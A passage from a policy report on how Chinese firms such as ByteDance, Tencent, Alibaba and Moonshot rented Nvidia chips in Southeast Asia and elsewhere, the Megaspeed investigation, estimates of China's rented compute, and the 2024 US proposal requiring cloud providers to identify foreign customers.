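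Aolani told the Journal that it had about $100 million worth of hardware at the time, so the plan would have made its holdings at least 25 times larger. It was not clear who was paying for the expansion. If ByteDance was, Aolani's ownership might have been partly a formality. That alone would probably not have changed the legal result, but Aolani's case would have been weaker if it had also let ByteDance operate the hardware.

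The deal required no licence as long as Aolani kept control of the machines and had no Chinese parent company. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had no objections and considered the deal consistent with US export controls.

Reports of the plan rely on unnamed sources and differ on its progress. Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* (2026) said ByteDance already had access to Blackwell chips, while Reuters said it was still working to deploy them. Shipping records later gave firmer evidence that Aivres was supplying such clusters. According to Asia Times, a New York Times investigation published in September 2026 drew on thousands of these records, as well as corporate documents and supply contracts. It found that, from April 2024 to February 2026, Aivres had shipped at least $5.6 billion worth of advanced equipment to Southeast Asia. Computers with Blackwell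 chips made up over $3 billion of that. The end customers included ByteDance and Alibaba, another large Chinese technology company.

According to Kommersant, the Blackwell computers went to Aolani and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company with operations in Malaysia. The figures do not show how much of ByteDance's planned cluster had arrived. Aolani gave its figure of $100 million in March, just after the period the records cover, so either most of the $3 billion in computers had gone to Megaspeed or Aolani had received machines it was not yet using.

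Eastern Mirror says the Aivres servers were diverted from Southeast Asia to China, while Asia Times says they served Chinese customers, which they could do without leaving Malaysia.

### Who knew the tenant and who had to ask

The sums in these reports are not directly comparable, because two are estimates of what the hardware cost and the other two are rents.

| Tenant | Owner and location | Chips | Reported sum |
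|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat, Jakarta | About 2,300 Blackwell | About $100 million for hardware |
| Tencent | Datasection, Osaka area and Sydney | A large part of 15,000 Blackwell | More than $1.2 billion in rental contracts |
| ByteDance | Aolani, Malaysia | About 36,000 Blackwell, planned | More than $2.5 billion for hardware |
| Tencent | Oracle, Southeast Asia | About 100,000, type undisclosed | $7 billion in rent over five years |

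In all four cases, a licence might have been required only for delivering the chips to their owner. The seller had to check the buyer but had no general duty to find out who would rent the chips, and the owner did not have to ask BIS before renting them to a Chinese customer.

Yet the companies closest to the tenants often knew who they were. Aivres found INF Tech for Indosat, and Aolani had been leasing to ByteDance for a year before the larger plan became public. The Malaysian data centre knew who its tenant was and suggested how to disguise it. It is less clear whether Datasection knew, because its contract ran through NowNaw, but Ishihara's refusal to confirm or deny the tenant's name does not suggest that he was unaware of it.

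Nvidia was further from the tenants. Huang and Lin observe that several layers of intermediaries usually separated it from Chinese users, which made it hard to tell whether anyone had broken a rule. Nvidia could investigate to some extent, as its 2024 audits showed. But an audit of only the tenant's registered company would have found a Malaysian firm with Malaysian directors, and the offshore parent would have made the link to Beijing hard to trace.

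Nvidia defended the leases to Tencent and ByteDance by saying that the export rules allow companies to build such clouds "by design". The rules did allow them, but the suggestion that BIS wanted this is less convincing, because BIS had expressed concern about rented computing in 2023. In June 2025 Nvidia had argued more broadly to Huang and Lin that US national and economic security benefited from having the world's cloud services run on American infrastructure rather than that of foreign competitors.

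Some owners found tenants for these leases before they bought the hardware. Indosat did so with INF Tech. Adam Ooi, a director at a Malaysian family office, put $5 million into a fund whose manager bought hundreds of Nvidia servers after signing up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia. Ooi told Huang and Lin that the fund had persuaded him that "we should move fast before the rules tighten up". Both buyers could have named their first tenants if BIS had required sellers to ask. A cloud company could reasonably object that a seller cannot predict who will rent a chip over its whole working life, which is a serious difficulty for hourly rental but less so for these leases.

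## Megaspeed, a Singapore company serving Chinese tenants

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, was another big customer of Aivres, besides Aolani. Its largest known customer is a subsidiary of Alibaba. If Megaspeed was really Singaporean and kept its chips where it said it did, this business was probably as lawful as the leases to Tencent and ByteDance. But US investigators suspect that some of the hardware went to China, and Singapore's police are checking whether servers left Malaysia for somewhere else. Neither has publicly shown that either happened.

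### From a games company to an Nvidia partner

The company began in 2015 as 7Road International and became Megaspeed International in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026), a Reuters report. Thairath Online, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, calls it a spin-off from the Chinese games company 7Road Holdings. 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company owned by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. In November 2023 she sold it to a Singaporean shell company whose owner, Tan Yong Pong, is now Megaspeed's chief executive. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner.

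BIS's headquarters test took effect the same month. Alice Huang kept running the company after the sale. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that she was a Hong Kong resident who was not based in Singapore, and that she knowingly gave police inaccurate information to play down her role. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. If she managed Megaspeed from Hong Kong, BIS could argue that the company's real headquarters was there. In January 2024, the Semiconductor Industry Association had asked BIS to settle this kind of question.

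C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, reports that Megaspeed has a network of ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Megaspeed denies breaking export rules and told Constantin (2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*) that Huang has had no role at the company since August 2025.

### Alibaba's deposits

Thairath Online reports that Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. C4ADS estimates that the company imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, about 800 times that amount.

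Internal records suggest that much of the money came from Alibaba. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total (the headline is in Singapore dollars). That total overstates the size of the business. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains that it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, as well as about $300 million in agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries.

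Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, appears repeatedly as a customer. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, under an agreement to supply computing power until March 2028. Each deposit comes to about $3.45 million per unit. In July, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered 249 units with GB300s, a later Blackwell model, for $804 million, or about $3.2 million each, plus $136 million of components. Alibaba's deposits therefore roughly matched the price of buying such hardware outright.

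Some of Megaspeed's purchases also match Alibaba's agreements exactly. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with H200s, an improved version of the H100, and Apex had a $445 million agreement for 2,248 computing modules. Another agreement that the Straits Times lists under Alibaba, for $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). A rack of 72 GB300s provides 180 petaflops at 16 bits without sparsity, so 249 racks provide exactly that amount. Megaspeed appears to have ordered these machines specifically for Alibaba, although Reuters could not establish which orders went through.

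According to AsiaOne's earlier report, Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance, and Speedmatrix pledged its entire business to Apex as collateral. Speedmatrix had assets of 8.8 billion ringgit, or about $2.2 billion, at the end of 2024. A person familiar with the deal told Reuters that such prepayments are common in the industry.

Still, Alibaba bore much of the financial risk of owning the chips. Apex could pay for them through a lease without the licence it would have needed to buy them. If Megaspeed had defaulted, Apex would probably have needed a licence to take possession of its collateral.

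### The chips and the buildings

The largest orders from Speedmatrix to Aivres that the Straits Times lists add up to about $2.5 billion. They include 3,450 servers with H100s, 3,066 with H200s, and GB300 units. If each server holds eight chips and each GB300 unit is a rack of 72, Speedmatrix ordered about 70,000 chips.

Megaspeed rented space for its machines from other companies. In May 2025 it agreed to pay YTL DC South $897 million over seven years for 96 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia, and had to provide a $300 million bank guarantee. That August it recorded a proposed $781 million deal with Computility Technology for another 100 megawatts, to be ready in 2026. It also had smaller Malaysian leases with Bridge Data Centres, GDS and Brightray Science. In Thailand it planned to install 85 racks of GB200s at a Bangkok data centre, and in Indonesia it had a project for Alibaba with 625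 systems.

TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes Megaspeed's customers as Chinese tech giants, but Alibaba is the only one Reuters names from the records. The records do not show who ultimately used the computing power. Alibaba runs a large cloud business, so some of the users may have been its customers.

### Leasing or smuggling

Megaspeed's rentals to Alibaba may have been lawful. But if the company was really headquartered in Hong Kong or mainland China, its suppliers needed licences for chips they delivered after the headquarters test took effect, even if those chips never left Malaysia. Sending servers on to China without a licence would have been illegal whoever owned the company. Megaspeed could also have leased most of its chips lawfully and smuggled the rest.

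Much of the public evidence fits any of these accounts. A company lawfully renting chips to Alibaba would also import huge numbers of them into Malaysia, take Chinese money and buy from a supplier with ties to Inspur. AsiaOne notes that the internal records do not show hardware reaching China. This is some evidence against smuggling, but a company that smuggled servers would be unlikely to record it in its contract approvals.

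The most suspicious evidence is Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centres, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. The missing chips may have gone to China, but they may also have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not visit. Megaspeed was still arranging 100 megawatts of new space in August 2025, so some delay between delivery and installation would not be surprising.

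Another summary of the investigation, by Crypto News Navigator, describes a Chinese company that used Megaspeed's branding and advertised jobs near a site in Shanghai for people to work on restricted Nvidia chips. This is also suspicious, but an engineer in Shanghai can work remotely on chips in Johor. The Straits Times also links to a report that a site in China with ties to Alice Huang used Nvidia's Blackwell technology. That would be much stronger evidence of smuggling if the chips were physically at the site and had come from Megaspeed.

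C4ADS traced 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, which passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It does not attribute them to Megaspeed. The shipments were worth $13.4 million, equal to about 0.3% of Megaspeed's reported imports. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade because they cover only chips identified by name in public records.

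### What the inspections found

Nvidia's checks found no diversion, according to Thairath Online. But to rule out diversion, Nvidia would have needed a complete list of the chips Megaspeed had received, including those inside other companies' servers, and would have had to find them all at about the same time. Otherwise Megaspeed could have shown inspectors the chips it was leasing to Alibaba, and they would have learned little about the others.

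The US government's check was limited in a more basic way, because its agents could not count the servers that Singapore was investigating. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to its joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). The next month, BIS agents visited Megaspeed in Singapore and interviewed Alice Huang. They could ask about the servers and look at paperwork, but the Ministry of Home Affairs says the servers had passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia without entering the local market. The two departments have not published what they found.

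Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that June. The GB300 order from Aivres, a server maker, is dated July. If Aivres delivered it, Megaspeed kept getting Nvidia's newest chips through Aivres after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Nvidia has since said it does not plan to sell to Aivres, according to AsiaOne's report on the records.

Singapore's police had opened their own investigation in February 2025. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so the police were investigating whether companies had lied in Singapore about where the servers were going. They could not establish this without records from other countries. Supermicro, an American server maker, gave them little cooperation. The ministry says Singapore asked US authorities for help in July 2025 and several times from September, and received little.

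The US and Singapore governments had been investigating Megaspeed separately for months. Singapore learned of the US interest only on 24 June 2025, the day of the BIS visit. In February 2026 its police concluded that they lacked enough evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for the inaccurate information and barred her from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the case began. Malaysia's trade ministry saw no clear evidence of violations, according to Crypto News Navigator.

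Megaspeed's hardware may now be harder to trace. The Tom's Hardware article *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that Bridge Data Centres ended its contract with Megaspeed and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity at a Malaysian site to another cloud provider. Any servers Megaspeed had there would have had to move, and investigators would have to find out where.

### The dispute in Washington

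In November 2026 the case became a political scandal. ChinaTechNews' *What Is Megaspeed?* (2026) cites a New York Times report that US intelligence officials believe China's Ministry of State Security recruited Alice Huang to gather information. The allegation is unproven, China denies it, and Singapore did not investigate her for espionage. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of a relationship between him and Alice Huang and reports that she had helped arrange chip smuggling. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later, on 23 November.

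Jensen Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). At the hearing on 3 December, he apologised for falling short of company standards and said he now believed that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. He also said that Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The official's statement does not establish what Megaspeed did, since a customer can smuggle chips without its supplier's knowledge.

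Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for the slow response. He told reporters that the Treasury, Defense and State departments had all favoured restrictions on Megaspeed and that only Commerce could impose them, according to *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026). *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that he had confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about it in the White House Situation Room.

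Commerce came closest to replying in a joint statement with the Justice Department on 17 November. The departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting, and pointed out that Commerce had started the investigation and that Justice had taken the lead on the criminal side after the June 2025 visit. They did not mention the Treasury or explain why Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List 17 months after that visit. Commerce may have been waiting for the prosecutors, but it did not say so. The same week, the government issued the November 2026 rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council had drafted.

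BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November, along with Apex and five other companies. They now need a licence for everything subject to the EAR, and BIS will normally refuse it. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. It also reports that a committee from several departments made the decision, so Commerce, which chairs the committee, may have had slightly less control than Bessent suggested.

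Alibaba called the listing of Apex a mistake and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. If Apex was only a tenant, it had no chips to divert. BIS may suspect that the lease gave Apex more control over the hardware than a tenant normally has, or it may have used the Entity List to discourage the renting itself.

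## How much rented computing power matters: Kimi K3 and the 2026 review

In mid-July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that anyone can download. It scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the newest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The result surprised the industry because Moonshot had comparatively little computing power (Yu, 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*). US officials soon suggested that some of that power had come from rented chips.

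### Where Moonshot trained K3

ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot in a 22 July post on X of acquiring servers with GB300s and using other GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also said Moonshot had trained K3 on answers collected from Anthropic's model Fable, a practice called distillation.

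Kratsios did not name the owner of the Thai chips or make clear how much of K3's training took place there. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the alleged supply as a mix of purchased systems and time on foreign clouds. Only the purchases would have needed a licence, unless the owner of the Thai chips was a Chinese company.

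Moonshot may also have had Nvidia chips inside China. Bloomberg obtained documents showing a deal to rent 32 B300 servers there, according to Stan (2026) in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*. Grunewald (2026) writes in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the servers belonged to a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. At eight chips per server, the deal would cover only 256 chips, probably too few for the main training run of a model this size.

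### The August review

A few days after Kratsios's post, BIS's enforcement arm began to review how Chinese AI companies get access to Nvidia chips abroad. Stanciuc, citing a Bloomberg report of 7 August, says officials were drawing up one list of countries where black-market dealers send chips on to China and another of countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely, which was legal at the time.

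BIS had known about rented chips since at least 2023, but now an official had linked them to a Chinese model close to the best American ones, an outcome export controls were supposed to prevent. The review does not seem to have been part of a larger plan. Kratsios had not coordinated his post with the Commerce Department, which had earlier shelved a draft rule restricting chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand.

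An enforcement office has reason to study legal business because a lease can hide something illegal. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, lists three ways a Chinese tenant could get into trouble. It could rent while on the Entity List, use a shell company to hide its real owner from the provider, or ship the chips to China. The first is less settled than Caijing suggests, since BIS had never clearly said that renting made a listed company a party to the chip sale. Officials could also use the second list to decide where a future rule should apply, if BIS had the authority to write one.

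### Counting the rented chips

Most estimates of China's computing power use H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same amount. The unit is based on operations per second and leaves out memory, networking and software, so it probably overstates the performance of Chinese-made chips.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimated in October 2026 that Chinese AI companies got about 24% of their computing power from data centres abroad and 22% from smuggled chips. The Korean news report *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026) gives these figures. IFP also projected how the amounts would grow if the trend before the November rule continued. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports the same projection for rented power.

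*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, reached its total in two ways. One writer added up legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese production and chips that Chinese companies can use abroad. A colleague estimated how much computing China's AI workloads require, without seeing the first result. The two figures nearly matched, but the colleague warned that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

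The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* tries only to set limits on the amount. It starts from data showing that the main American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, subtracts what US AI companies rent, and estimates how much of the rest Chinese customers could be using. Cloud companies do not publish how much Chinese customers rent, and the author knows of none that gives the figure to the US government.

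In April 2026, the research group Epoch AI published an estimate of chip smuggling that combines two methods. The first takes a database of alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025 and adjusts for false reports and undiscovered cases. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers by the size of their deals.

| Estimate | What it covers | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | Rented abroad, end of 2026 | 1.0 million | Not reported |
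| IFP | All Chinese AI computing, end of 2026 | 4.6 million | Not reported |
| IFP | Rented abroad, end of 2027 | 2.8 million | Not reported |
| IFP | All Chinese AI computing, end of 2027 | 8.8 million | Not reported |
| ChinaTalk, from chips | All Chinese computing, including rented | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million (90% confidence) |
| ChinaTalk, from workloads | Computing that Chinese AI needs | 2.8 million | Not reported |
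| *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* | Possible cloud rental | No central figure | 670,000 to 9 million |
| Epoch AI | Smuggled by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

IFP's figure of one million rented H100-equivalents is plausible. The leases to INF Tech, Tencent and ByteDance, together with Megaspeed's orders, total roughly 330,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, if a Blackwell chip equals 2.5 H100s and ByteDance's plan is counted in full. Journalists have probably not found every lease, so a total two or three times as large would not be surprising. The upper limit of nine million is much less likely, since it is about twice IFP's estimate of all the computing power China has.

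The figures for chips inside China fit together less well. IFP's percentages leave about 2.5 million H100-equivalents for legal imports and Chinese-made chips combined, while Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.2 million at the end of 2025. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, would add the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s (about 160,000 to 400,000 H100s) in 2026, according to IFP figures that David Feith cited in June testimony published by the Hudson Institute. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US began allowing their sale in December 2025. Even with the higher Huawei figure, the total is only about 1.6 million, which is 900,000 short. Other Chinese chip makers may supply part of the difference, but a gap this size suggests that rental's share could easily be several percentage points higher or lower than 24%.

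Some chips are also hard to classify. According to Grunewald, Nvidia's audit in late 2025 failed to find about 50,000 of the at least 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had imported. Nvidia later said it had identified substantially all of them. If so, most were presumably for rental, but any that went to China should be counted as smuggled.

In IFP's projection for 2027, rented chips would have supplied 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies gained that year. That is about 43%, which is higher than rental's present share.

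### What SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts measures

In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (2026), published by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip supply chain, Patel, Doug and colleagues wrote on 12 November that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. They linked the figure to smuggling and excluded chips that Nvidia had designed for China to stay within US limits. The figure does not measure rental, because a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is not in China.

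It is less clear whether the figure includes H200s sold under licence, but they would hardly change it. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, uses 1,400 watts, Grunewald's 40,000 H200s would need 56 megawatts, less than 4% of the total.

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts the 1.5 gigawatts into as many as 1.5 million smuggled chips. That allows only 1,000 watts per chip, which is low for a complete system. At 1,400 watts per chip, the total is about 1.1 million, close to the one million smuggled H100-equivalents that IFP's percentages imply. The match is rough because Blackwell chips use more power and do more computation than H100s.

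SemiAnalysis published some of its evidence on 4 December in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). The value of servers that China records as coming from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records sending to China. *No Red Flags* attributes much of the gap to China recording where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in China's figures. The figures also include ordinary servers, but average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 for machines coming through Indonesia and Malaysia suggest that many contain AI chips.

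Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 per server and eight chips in each, that would be about 220,000 chips, or 0.3 gigawatts. The rest of SemiAnalysis's 1.5-gigawatt total must come from earlier years or from the firm's private data, which outsiders cannot easily check. For 2024 and 2025, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares China's record of $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia with Malaysia's record of $0.6 billion in exports. The public data is good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but it does not confirm SemiAnalysis's total.

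### Training abroad, serving at home

People in the data centre business told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies train their models abroad and run them for users in China. A finished model can run on smaller groups of weaker chips than it needed for training. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that by October 2025 Chinese developers had begun to serve strong models on Huawei and Cambricon chips, and to train a few on Chinese chips.

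Not every company divides the work this way. ByteDance wanted its Malaysian cluster partly for customers outside China. Moonshot approached European data centres mainly about capacity for serving users, although it also asked about training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. It would therefore be wrong to treat all one million rented H100-equivalents as training capacity, and none of the figures above shows what share is used for training.

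Chinese models also run on American chips that no Chinese company rents. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help these models spread. Because K3's weights are public, a cloud company in Ohio can offer the model to its customers without Moonshot renting any chips.

### Would K3 exist without rented chips?

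Even if Moonshot did train K3 mostly in Thailand, it might have managed without the chips there. A cluster equal to 20,000 H100s would be less than 1% of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total computing power, so China had enough. But Moonshot would have had to get that computing power from companies already using it, and would have needed enough of it in one place. Some other Chinese project would then have lost its chips, so considering only whether K3 could have done without foreign chips understates what rental added.

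Chinese-made chips could not have replaced the rented ones quickly. Feith testified that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that Huawei's newest, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. If Huawei made chips at the highest rate IFP estimates for 2026, it would need two and a half years to make the equivalent of one million H100s, and it has other customers to supply.

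Better methods explain some of K3's success. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from a Bank of Finland research institute, describes how Chinese companies responded to scarce computing power with their own innovations. A developer that needs fewer chips for a given result depends less on renting, but rented chips are still useful because it can do more with each one.

Distillation may have saved Moonshot some work too. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, argues that Chinese developers keep the gains they make by distilling each new generation of American models. It cites an April 2026 White House memorandum on deliberate, industrial-scale efforts to do this by foreign entities, mainly in China. Fable can account for only part of K3's performance. Anthropic launched Fable for general use on 9 June (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), about five weeks before K3 came out. Training a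 model of K3's size usually takes months, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers only near the end, though it may have been collecting answers from older American models for longer. It still needed chips to train K3 on any answers it collected.

Losing the rented chips would more likely have delayed K3 than prevented it. 정 reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year without overseas computing power. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag behind competitors at up to nine months, but that estimate reflects a crackdown on distillation and the state of Chinese chips as well as export controls.

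The effect on Moonshot's next model could be larger. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July the company was seeking more Blackwell chips for K4, which it planned to make much bigger than K3. Moonshot has since dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia because of the November rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. K4 should therefore be a better test than K3 of how much Moonshot needs foreign data centres, if outsiders can find out which chips it used.

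## The 2024 proposal to make cloud providers identify their customers

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on 29 January, would have made American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those that trained large AI models. The companies could still have rented chips to Chinese customers. Two presidents had ordered the Commerce Department to draft such a rule. The proposal was not a response to the comments on BIS's October 2023 questions about rented chips, although BIS published it 12 days after the deadline for those comments.

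### Two executive orders

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, to counter foreign hackers. They were renting American servers to steal data, spy and attack critical infrastructure, then moving to other rented servers before investigators could trace them. Trump told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US providers to verify who their foreign customers were. The department asked for advice in September 2021 and received 21 comments, but took more than two more years to produce a draft.

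President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, covered AI in general and added two instructions about cloud services. US providers would have to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with hacking. They would also have to make sure foreign resellers of their capacity verified their own customers.

Both presidents relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The draft rule was therefore not part of the EAR, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not have to revisit its 2009 opinion that renting out a computer is not an export. According to a BIS announcement, an office that protects domestic information and communications systems from foreign adversaries handled the work. BIS had taken on that programme only in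 2022.

### One customer, from sign-up to report

Suppose the rule is in force and a Beijing developer, through its Singapore subsidiary, asks to rent a thousand H100s from a neocloud in Ohio for 90 days. The draft text, which the online archive AGORA reproduces as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, requires the neocloud to have a written customer identification programme and to follow it before opening the account.

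The neocloud first has to find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. If they were, it could stop there. The subsidiary is a Singapore company, so the neocloud has to collect:

- its name, and any other names it does business under
- its principal place of business, the country under whose laws it exists and the places from which it will use the chips
- the means and source of payment
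- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which it logs in, with the date and time of each login

The neocloud needs the same details for each beneficial owner, meaning any individual who either exercises "substantial control" over the customer or owns or controls at least 25% of it. If one founder owns 60% of the Beijing parent, which owns all of the subsidiary, the founder is a beneficial owner. If ten investors own 10% each, none of them qualifies through ownership alone, and the neocloud has to work out who is in control. BIS asked the public what "substantial control" should mean.

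The list does not include the owners' nationality or the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters, although the headquarters test for chip sales depends on that location. BIS also left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome. In this case, the founder's home address and the logins from Beijing would probably reveal the connection to China. But a customer that tried harder to appear Singaporean might pass the check while answering every question accurately.

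Next, the neocloud verifies the customer's information. It can use documents, other methods or both, as long as it forms a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is. Its programme must set out when it will refuse an account, what a customer may do while checks continue and when it will close an account it cannot verify. BIS estimated that collecting, checking and recording the information would take an employee 20 minutes on average. That is plausible for someone renting one chip with a credit card, but much less so for a company with an offshore parent.

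Once the neocloud is satisfied, it can open the account. The draft does not require it to turn the customer away for being a Chinese-owned subsidiary, or even to tell BIS that the subsidiary has signed up.

The neocloud would have to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about the customer if it knows that the rental could result in a large model with capabilities useful for hacking, such as finding software flaws. "Knowledge" has the same meaning as in the Export Administration Regulations. BIS put no number on "large" in the draft. It planned to publish technical conditions separately and update them as AI improved, and said they might include a minimum amount of computing power used in training.

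If the developer's model meets those conditions, the neocloud has 15 days to file a report. The report gives the customer's details, the estimated number of operations in the training run, the run's start and end dates, and the type of chip. It also describes any security breaches in the past four years that exposed weights or source code, and how the customer will protect the finished model's weights.

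The neocloud can calculate an upper limit on the number of operations from its own bill. A thousand chips running for 90 days use 2.16 million chip-hours. At the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion operations per second, that comes to about 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations. The real figure will be lower, since chips do not always run at full speed and developers use some of the chip time for experiments.

BIS can respond with further questions, which the neocloud has another 15 days to answer. But the developer does not have to wait for approval. It can start training before BIS has seen the report and download the finished model, just as it could without the rule.

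The neocloud would have had to keep its customer records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. These records were mainly for law enforcement, and BIS would not have routinely received them. Each year the neocloud would have sent BIS a certificate describing its foreign customer base, including the number of customers and the number of foreign accounts it had failed to verify. The certificate would not have shown how much computing power customers in each country had rented. BIS could have worked out part of China's share from the reports on training runs, but not the part that Chinese companies used to serve finished models.

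### Resellers and unusual arrangements

The developer might instead rent from a reseller in Singapore that gets its capacity from the neocloud. The reseller must then identify the developer, and the neocloud must ensure that the reseller has an adequate programme for doing so. The reseller has 15 days to report a training run to the neocloud, which must pass the report on to BIS within 30 days of the transaction. The neocloud must end the relationship within 30 days if it knows that the reseller has failed to fix a problem with its checks.

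The proposal could have helped identify the customers behind leases like Tencent's in Japan, which was arranged through another company, NowNaw. If an American company had owned the chips, NowNaw would have been a foreign reseller and would have had to name Tencent.

BIS gave examples of less obvious cases. An American company might pay for part of its investment in a foreign AI developer with credits for its own cloud. It has to report this if it has reason to believe the developer will use the credits to train a large model of the relevant kind. An American company might also agree to train such a model for a foreign customer on machines in someone else's building. The company doing the training has to report it, and the owner of the building does not.

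### Cutting off customers and countries

BIS also proposed a procedure for using the power to cut off access that Trump had given the Commerce Secretary in 2021. The Secretary could forbid US providers to open or keep accounts for a particular foreign person or company, or for people in a particular country, or could set conditions on those accounts. Before acting against a country, the Secretary would have to find that a significant number of people there were using American cloud services for hacking or offering services that hackers used. Acting against a single person or company would require finding a pattern of such conduct.

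Training a large model would not by itself have met either test. BIS could have used the training reports to decide which providers to inspect. It could then have recommended changes, or reviewed a transaction under a separate power over information technology. This would have given BIS some influence over a Chinese customer's training run, but only case by case.

The power would have been slow even against hackers. In its explanation of the draft, BIS says a decision would take effect 30 days after publication, but the draft text gives providers at least 180 days to comply. A decision would have expired after 365 days unless the Secretary renewed it. With a 180-day delay, it would have bound providers for only about six months of its first year.

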